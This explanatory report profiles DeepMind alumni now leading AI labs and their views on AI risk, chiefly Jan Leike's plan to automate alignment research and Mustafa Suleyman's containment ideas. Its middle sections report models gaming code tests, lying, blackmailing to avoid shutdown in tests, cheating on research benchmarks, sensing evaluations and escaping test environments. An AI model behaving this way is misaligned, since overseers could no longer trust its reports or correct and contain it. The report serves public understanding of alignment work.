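# DeepMind alumni who lead other AI labs, and how they describe AI risk

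## Who left DeepMind to lead other AI labs?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Much of DeepMind's early fame came from games. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. But the founders wanted to build something far more general. Kosner reports in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* that Ioannis Antonoglou, an engineer who joined in 2012 as employee number 25, was drawn to DeepMind because he thought nobody else was giving serious thought to building artificial general intelligence.

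Six people who worked at DeepMind now lead AI companies, research groups or safety teams elsewhere. Suleyman and Karén Simonyan are at Microsoft, Arthur Mensch runs the French company Mistral, Misha Laskin and Antonoglou run Reflection AI in New York, and Jan Leike works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Only Suleyman was an executive at DeepMind; the other five were researchers and engineers, some of whom ran teams. Leike leads a team, not a company, so he can't decide Anthropic's conduct the way Mensch can decide Mistral's.

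### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is an ordinary one today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for either, and people use both terms loosely. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft provides update on its AI efforts following OpenAI partnership change* (2025) describes superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans "across a broad range of tasks", which is a lower bar than nearly all intellectual tasks. Antonoglou, talking to Kosner, applies "superintelligent" to the behavior of a program that plays only Go. When two of these people disagree about superintelligence, they may mean different things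 by the word.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It is separate from capability, since a model that is able to do what someone asked may still do something else because its training rewarded that instead.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Customers use a closed model by sending prompts to the developer's servers, and the developer can change the terms or cut off their access.

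Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outputs or actions that score well. A Go program plays a very large number of games, adjusting its parameters after each one so that the kinds of moves that win become more likely. The method requires a score, and Go has a perfect one, but most useful work does not. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a tactful letter.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets around that problem, and it comes up in three of the six careers. A model generates two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if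 A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The first model then trains by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a capable enough system can find answers that score well without being good. In *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Laskin, who built reward models professionally, treats this weakness as one of the main obstacles to dependable AI agents.

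### The six careers

| Person | Work at DeepMind | Left DeepMind | Post since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder and executive | 2019 (left Google in 2022) | Chief executive, Microsoft AI |
| Karén Simonyan | Image recognition and game-playing research | 2022 | Chief scientist of Microsoft's superintelligence team (named November 2025) |
| Arthur Mensch | How language models scale | 2023 | Chief executive, Mistral |
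| Ioannis Antonoglou | AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero; human feedback for Gemini | 2024 | President and chief technology officer, Reflection AI |
| Misha Laskin | Reward models for Gemini | 2024 | Chief executive, Reflection AI |
| Jan Leike | Early learning from human feedback | About 2021 | Co-leads Alignment Science, Anthropic (as of March 2025) |

Published dates for Suleyman's exit differ because he left DeepMind before he left Google. According to The Decoder, he left DeepMind in 2019, moved to a product management and AI policy job at Google, and left Google in 2022.

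Before DeepMind, Simonyan was known for his work on image recognition. At Oxford, he and Andrew Zisserman designed VGG, a 2014 network that got better results by stacking more layers than was usual at the time. He spent about seven years at DeepMind and was a principal research scientist, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders* (2024). Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2024), credits him with leading the development of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. Nadella was welcoming a new hire, though, and AlphaZero was a team effort in which Antonoglou also had a large part.

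In March 2022 Suleyman and Simonyan founded Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The company trained its own language models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a friendly companion and coach. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in a single round in 2023 and, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), more than $1.5 billion in total. Its backers included Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. By March 2024, Suleyman and Simonyan had both left the company.

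### How Inflection's leaders reached Microsoft

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. It had not bought their company. The fullest public account of what it did instead is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The arrangement had five parts:

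1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost the whole team moved. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
2. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement.
3. Microsoft made a further payment, in return for which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
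4. Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it already provided to Inflection and loosened the conditions on spending it.
5. Microsoft agreed to lend some of the departed engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

The CMA blacked out the sums. Reuters put the total at about $650 million and said the deal let Inflection reimburse its investors, in a report repeated in The Star's *UK clears Microsoft's partnership with Inflection AI* (2024). Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection is the most...*, called it a "non-acquisition". That is about right, because the investors got their money back, as they might have in a sale, while the company stayed formally independent.

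Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would have brought it little, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want a second one, Pi's users, or another trademark. The CMA's published decision has many gaps on Inflection's side, but it describes a firm struggling to develop Pi and its models to the standard of the leading ones. Moving to Microsoft let the team carry on with consumer AI and gave it the money to do so.

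Inflection continued as a much smaller business. It kept Pi and its latest model, Inflection-2.5, which it could still sell because Microsoft's licence was not exclusive. In Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024), the company named Sean White as chief executive and said it would now concentrate on custom models for business customers. Hoffman stayed on its board and also sat on Microsoft's. By late August 2024, Inflection had announced a cap on how many messages people could exchange with Pi.

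The CMA opened a formal inquiry on 16 July 2024 and first had to decide whether there was a merger to review. Under UK law, a merger occurs when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise can be just part of a business's activities, including a group of employees and what they know. The CMA reasoned that AI products go out of date quickly without constant development, so the people who develop them are the core of the business. Microsoft had hired nearly all of those people from Inflection and gained access to their earlier work, and they could continue Inflection's consumer plans at Microsoft. The CMA found that this was enough continuity to meet the legal test. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how may fall under merger control "even without further assets".

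A second test measured the companies' combined share of UK visits to chatbots. The CMA included OpenAI's ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it believed Microsoft's 2019 investment gave Microsoft material influence over OpenAI. This put the combined share above the legal threshold of 25%, although Inflection added between zero and five percentage points.

The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, largely because of the same small number. Pi had few UK users and had failed to keep more. Competitors told the CMA that Pi's selling point, emotional intelligence, put no real pressure on them, and that they could copy such features if customers came to value them. Inflection's business for corporate clients had barely started, and none of the potential customers who had looked at its models named a feature that made them more attractive than established rivals. The CMA therefore saw no realistic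 prospect of a substantial loss of competition, either in chatbots or in the models that power them. Its decision did not consider the safety of anyone's models.

### Their posts at Microsoft since then

At Microsoft, Suleyman first ran the company's consumer AI products, including Copilot, the search engine Bing and the browser Edge. In November 2025 Microsoft set up a team led by Suleyman to pursue superintelligence, and Fortune (2025) reported that Simonyan would be its chief scientist.

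On 17 March 2026, Microsoft merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, and left Suleyman to work on frontier models and superintelligence. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) presents this as freeing him from other duties, while GeekWire described it as narrowing his role. Both descriptions fit, because he lost the product that hundreds of millions of Windows users see and kept the research that his public statements are mostly about.

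Shortly afterwards, Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under Suleyman. By August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) was describing Farhadi as the leader of the superintelligence team. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported on his latest warnings. Most likely, Farhadi runs the team day to day and Suleyman oversees it.

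### Mensch and Mistral

Mensch worked in DeepMind's Paris office on how language models improve with scale. He co-authored its 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, which examined how large a model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a fixed amount of computing power. Developers had usually used most of any increase in computing power to make models larger. The Chinchilla team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to size times text, so four times as much computing power should go to a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text.

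DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test this. It had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion, using about the same amount of training compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which matters a great deal to a company with less money than its rivals.

Mensch left DeepMind in 2023 and founded Mistral in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. In *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA propia*, Soufi (2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion on 8 September 2026. Soufi calls the company Europe's great business hope in AI and likens its position to that of French art-house cinema facing Hollywood. The comparison is mostly about budgets, since €3 billion is a large sum for a European startup but a modest one for a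 frontier AI lab.

### Antonoglou, Laskin and Reflection

Antonoglou has a long record in reinforcement learning. He worked on DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen, and then on AlphaGo, where his job was to make the neural networks run fast enough on Google's new and unreliable chips.

The programs that followed needed less and less human input. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go the same way, given only the rules. MuZero was not given the rules, so it learned a model of how each game works and used it to plan ahead. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google put Antonoglou in charge of human-feedback training for its new language model, Gemini.

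Laskin trained as a physicist and turned to AI because of AlphaGo. After a research post at Berkeley, he joined DeepMind's Toronto office in 2021 to work on general agents, meaning systems that take many steps on their own towards a goal. Antonoglou asked him to lead the work on reward models for Gemini. Laskin and Antonoglou both thought that language models could do many things but not reliably, and that reinforcement learning could fix this. They expected to make faster progress on their own.

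They founded Reflection in March 2024. Kosner writes for Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that has invested in the company, so the admiring tone deserves less weight, but *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), published in *Fortune*, gives the same founding date.

At first the pair applied reinforcement learning to other developers' open-weight models. Once the best of those were Chinese, and so unsuitable for the governments and regulated firms they hoped to sell to, they decided to train their own from scratch, and in October 2025 they raised $2 billion to do it. In April 2026 Laskin put the company's valuation at $25 billion. The company signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX in June for Nvidia chips in the Colossus 2 data center, and a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius in July. Together the two deals come to more than three times the October 2025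 round. The company did not release its first model, Beam, until October 2026, so the valuation rested on the founders and on expected demand for Western open models.

### Leike

Leike was the only one of the six whose main job at DeepMind was safety. He holds a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory from the Australian National University, and he says on his personal page that he prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the central publication, came out in 2017. Paul Christiano of OpenAI was its first author, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was a co-author.

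In its best-known experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

Around 2021 Leike moved to OpenAI, where he worked on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with this method to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT grew out of that work. Leike went on to co-lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people, until he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. As of March 2025, he was co-leading its Alignment Science team. He is working on how to train an AI system to follow human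 intent on tasks whose results, unlike those of the backflip experiment, people cannot easily judge.

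## Why does Jan Leike think alignment can be solved?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike explained the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, episode 24 of the AXRP podcast (2023). The team would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human expert, make sure people could trust it, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike has since left OpenAI for another employer, but he still has the same plan.

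Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever left. In posts on X that Fortune (2024) quoted, he wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power, despite OpenAI's promises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do", according to The Blaze, and disputed none of the specifics. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team.

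By the end of the month Leike was at Anthropic. The Verge reported in *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* that he named three topics he would work on there. The first, scalable oversight, covers methods that help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided. The second, weak-to-strong generalization, is about getting good behavior from a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. The third, automated alignment research, was the core of the old plan.

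### Why a human-level researcher might be enough

Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, a blog post from January 2026, is the fullest recent statement of his case. It starts by conceding that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read what a model produces and judge whether it is good. Developers depend on this when they make training data, review transcripts and measure progress. Once models act in ways that people can't follow, many of these methods will stop working as they do now. Leike calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved.

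Leike argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they can trust it to do the research well. They could check such a model because its work would be at a level human researchers can read, in the field they know best. The model would then work on aligning a superintelligence. Leike reasons that if people are able to work out how to do this, a model with human-level research ability can too.

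That last step depends heavily on whether people can solve the problem at all, and whether they can do it in the time they have. Automation mostly adds quantity, since a developer can run many copies of a model at once. So the argument is stronger if alignment research needs more researchers than if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

Another difficulty, which Leike raises himself, is that some tasks are "fuzzy", meaning that even experts can't reliably grade the result. Alignment research is full of such tasks, like deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025, but Leike writes that they "haven't really made much progress". He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team has trustworthy answers are ones where reasoning doesn't help, so techniques that depend on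 reasoning don't help either.

Leike thinks the plan to automate alignment research can work even if models lack research taste. Researchers can quantify progress in several areas of alignment, so a model can work on those without much taste. Developers could also train models on examples of good research judgment, or let them try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate them. If all of that fails, AI would still do the engineering while people made the research judgments, which Leike says take up only a very small part of his team's time.

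The share of time may be the wrong measure, though. If judgment takes 5% of a team's hours, automating everything else would make the team at most 20 times faster, because the 5% still happens at human speed. That would be a large gain, but research on making AI more capable may speed up even more, since its results are often easier to score. Leike writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, has begun and may leave little time for aligning superintelligence.

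### What changed during 2025

Leike was less confident a year earlier. The first models that developers trained heavily with reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often gamed the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to prevent a shutdown. Leike wrote a worried internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

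The main evidence that changed his mind comes from automated auditing. An AI auditor gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate AI judge then grades the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models (May), and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. Leike considers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5, so the improvement was not limited to one company. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

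Leike was most impressed by how little work the improvement took. Agentic misalignment is when a model working on its own takes harmful steps, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goal. To reduce it, Anthropic added some example answers, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. The rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and was still at that level in January.

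The audit scores deserve some suspicion because Anthropic uses them to decide what to fix, so part of any improvement may come from training towards the audit. The auditor and the judge are also language models with blind spots. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available, and adds that fixed tests and users' impressions also indicate improvement. The improvement is probably real for the kinds of misbehavior that auditors look for, but it is weaker evidence about anything else.

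Claude was also taking over more of the research. By January it wrote almost all of the team's research code, ran standard experiments mostly on its own and did most of the transcript reading. Versions since Sonnet 3.7 had passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview, which tests research ability. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike therefore expects the automated alignment researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards gradually too.

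### How well automated researchers do

One of the numbers Leike has in mind is performance gap recovered, or PGR. It comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which he wrote at OpenAI with Collin Burns and others. They wanted an experiment that resembles people supervising a system more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. Researchers then compare the student with a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after learning from correct labels:

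PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 75%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. An automated researcher can try many training methods and measure the PGR of each. But calculating the ceiling requires correct answers, and the hard problem of alignment concerns tasks for which people don't have them.

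Later in 2026 Anthropic tried automated research on a wider range of problems. It asked Claude to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Three to five public benchmarks typically measured each failure. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and some data, trained a model, tested it and started again. Its score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model's result from 60% to 90% would count as 75%. Anthropic rejected methods that harmed the model's general abilities and forbade Claude to train the model to copy Claude's own alignment. A monitoring agent read every method before it was run.

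Claude made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%.

That comparison overstates Claude's lead. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts at the deception problem and could learn from each, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after a test. The best human proposal was also far better than the average one, and Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of it. Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison either, but suggests that Claude could find promising methods for people to refine.

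The methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practiced on. Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix a more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its usual alignment training. Using just over 2,000 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

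This is close to what Leike's plan needs, a weaker model that can align its stronger successor. But it is still an easy version of the alignment problem, because people could understand the failures and had benchmarks for them. Anthropic also didn't check whether the fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worried Leike in early 2025.

Some of the automated researchers cheated. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could take test answers from a remote server and report only its best results, so it used another model to check about 1,600 transcripts for such behavior. That model found attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Claude's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models, which matters more than the 2.4% for a plan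 that depends on trusting automated researchers.

### The incidents of 2026

PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

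Leike's "essentially 0" refers to a different failure, so none of this contradicts it, but it does weaken the lesson he drew from it. Simple training removed a failure that Anthropic already knew about and could test for, whereas the recklessness came to light after models had entered other people's systems. Automated researchers that work towards benchmarks will have the same trouble with any failure that nobody has thought to measure.

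The incidents also bear on evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because of that suspicion, testers learn little about how it will behave in ordinary use. In January Leike thought evaluation awareness played only a minor role in the improvement. Anthropic had estimated its effect with "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It had also found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious, and the finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned. That is decent evidence for Leike's view, since a model that behaved well only out of suspicion should have behaved worse as it became less suspicious.

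The UK AI Security Institute has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a much newer model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Leike could still be right about Opus 4.5, because he was estimating how much suspicion changes a model's behavior, and the 96% measures only how often the suspicion arises. But when a model is suspicious that often, testers have almost no unsuspecting behavior to compare with and have to rely on white-box methods. Researchers would need to repeat the work on current models before applying his estimate to them.

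### Would automated researchers make the same mistakes?

A reader commenting on Leike's post raised a good objection to the plan. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, the same mistakes would appear throughout it, with nobody independent to catch them.

Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss it once in five. Replicating a result many times, as Leike suggests, therefore protects against random errors but not against a blind spot the reviewers share.

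The commenter adds that nobody can separate out the fuzzy parts of research and check them on their own, because a model writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgments about what to plot and which patterns to mention. As models surpass human abilities, human examples will guide those judgments less, so mistakes should become more common.

Anthropic's ten-failure test gives the objection some support. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods Claude proposed used the same published technique. The technique worked, so relying on it may simply have been sensible, but a human field in which 98% of proposals used one method would look unhealthy. Benchmarks that the researcher hasn't seen partly answer the objection, because results on a fixed test don't depend on the researcher's opinion of its own method. Reviewers built by other companies would also help. Neither helps much with fuzzy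 judgments, where the objection is strongest.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, is more worried than Leike. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as an internal document, and Leike was among those who gave feedback on it. Hubinger agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he doubts that this is much evidence about harder cases, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, or training models on long tasks where gaining power might help them score well. Leike treats the good results of 2025 as progress towards an automated researcher that can handle such cases. Hubinger's view seems safer for now, because nobody has yet tried the current alignment methods on a model whose work people can't understand.

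### The slowdown debate

Leike's plan needs time between the arrival of a good automated researcher and superintelligence. In 2026 many people inside the labs began to ask for ways to create that time. On 28 July employees of several companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

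Leike signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement (2026). He appears in akrolsmir's copy of the list, which has 1,134 signatures from the first day, 533 of them from Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also names him and quotes Anthropic's endorsement of the statement. Leike's entry in the list gives only his name and employer, so it doesn't show whether he wants to slow down now. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while saying that the current pace was not yet dangerous, and a colleague, Luke Bennett, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

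The argument intensified on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure, not fake. In his account, researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He gave up Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leike had made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2024, and Coxon extended it to Anthropic, the company Leike had moved to.

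Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's post, which does describe a plan, though perhaps Hubinger doesn't count handing the problem to an automated researcher as one. The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that Joe Benton, a former manager of Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, then called for more transparency and independent safeguards.

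On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He warned that large numbers of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. His proposal has three steps. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which gives outside evaluators a place inside the company, as Vonk notes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026). The other two are requests to everyone else. Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, quickly said they agreed, as CNA reported in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026).

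Agreeing commits chief executives to little while each waits for the others to act. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has pointed out that the company dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

Lack of time is an especially serious problem for automated alignment research. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Even very fast automated researchers might not finish in that time, and people would also have to check their work.

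Building those researchers may itself use up some of the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, observed in September that developers have mostly steered progress towards recursive self-improvement, and with it towards automated alignment researchers (*An Alien Mind*; summary by Mowshowitz, 2026). Alignment research takes much the same skills as other AI research, so a model that can do it can probably speed up the rest too. A coordinated slowdown would ease this problem more than any technical result in Leike's post.

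Leike doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's reply or Amodei's proposal, though a short post could easily have escaped notice. In his January post, he had already warned that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes that line alongside the view of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Greenblatt thinks political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could together reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

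## What limits does Mustafa Suleyman want on superintelligence?

Leike's plan assumes that someone will build superintelligence and focuses on how to align it. Suleyman thinks developers should first decide what kind to build. He wants it to be specialized, to have little autonomy, to accept being switched off and never to pass for a person. These limits grew out of a worry about control that he described in a book while he was still running Inflection.

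### Containment

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman argues that powerful technologies spread by default. Once a technology is useful, it gets cheaper, more people learn to make it, and rivals copy it. Governments have rarely prevented this for long. Ottoman rulers, for example, restricted printing for centuries, but it eventually spread there too.

Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, to spread in the same way and to be harder to control. Both improve quickly, have uses almost everywhere and let a few people do damage that once required an army. AI can also act without anyone approving each step. States fear falling behind, companies want profits and researchers want to publish, so anyone who considers stopping expects the others to continue.

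In the book, containment means a society's ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology, through laws and treaties as well as engineering. Suleyman thinks that without it, a small group could sooner or later cause a catastrophe, but that surveillance strict enough to rule that out could produce a dictatorship. He also thinks that giving up the technologies would leave people without tools they need against disease and climate change. He concludes that history makes containment look nearly impossible, but that people have to attempt it anyway. His proposals include much more safety research, outside audits, international treaties, and using the few companies that make advanced chips as a choke point to gain time.

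Societies may have succeeded in limiting technologies a little more often than Suleyman suggests, because the ones people dropped early are easy to forget. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have done it. Nuclear weapons, the book's main partial exception to the rule that technologies spread, have reached only nine states. But a bomb needs rare material and large facilities, while anyone who has a trained AI model's file can copy it for almost nothing. The nuclear case is therefore less encouraging for AI than it first seems, except at the training stage, which still needs a great many chips.

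### AI that seems conscious

Suleyman's next warning, in his August 2025 essay *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, was about AI that shows its users all the outward signs of consciousness but has no inner experience. He thought developers could build such a system within two or three years, using existing models, written prompts and ordinary code.

The traits the essay lists reinforce one another. A model with fluent language and a warm personality is already good company. If it also has a long memory, it can keep its stated likes and dislikes consistent across conversations, and they start to look like the preferences of someone with a past. If it also sets its own goals and pursues them while rarely needing approval, it seems to have a will.

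Suleyman admits that most of these features make an assistant more useful, so developers won't leave them out. He asks them instead to make the assistant always present itself as an AI and never claim to suffer, to feel jealousy or shame, or to want a life of its own. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement.

Some users already believe that their chatbot is a god, or fall in love with it, but Suleyman's main fear is political. He expects people to campaign for AI rights, including a right not to be switched off, and thinks this would divide societies and draw attention away from people and animals. He calls model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration, "both premature, and frankly dangerous". His worry is connected to containment, because people who believe a model can suffer will be reluctant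 to let anyone shut it down.

Suleyman's argument in the essay that deception or runaway self-improvement won't emerge unintentionally has held up badly. He reasons that developers would first have to design systems with memory, goals and self-learning loops. Developers do choose how much memory and autonomy a system gets, but they don't choose everything it learns to do with them. The lying and blackmail that worried Leike in early 2025 came from models that nobody had designed to behave that way.

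### Humanist superintelligence

In November 2025, Suleyman named his alternative "humanist superintelligence", which *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) defines as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. The essay distinguishes containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them).

He argues that a system able to improve itself would need both, repeatedly, for as long as it existed. Today's leading labs could not do this alone, because every startup and government with such a system would also have to succeed. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer. Until someone does, he would rather build superintelligence for particular domains, with real restrictions on its autonomy.

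Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20% and ordered more expensive tests, but they worked without colleagues, reference books or web searches, so the gap would be smaller in a real hospital. A system that only diagnoses illness doesn't need to run a business or move money, and Suleyman expects it to be easier to contain.

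But MAI-DxO, though a specialized product, works by coordinating general-purpose language models, and it got its best results with OpenAI's o3. Another of Suleyman's applications, a personal companion that helps everyone learn, work and feel supported, is hardly specialized. And in a shorter definition on Microsoft AI's website, Suleyman asks for control and alignment without mentioning particular domains. So he will probably have to rely mainly on the restrictions on autonomy to limit superintelligence.

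Suleyman also concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and that only coordination between companies and governments can fix this. The essay doesn't solve this problem, which *The Coming Wave* also raised.

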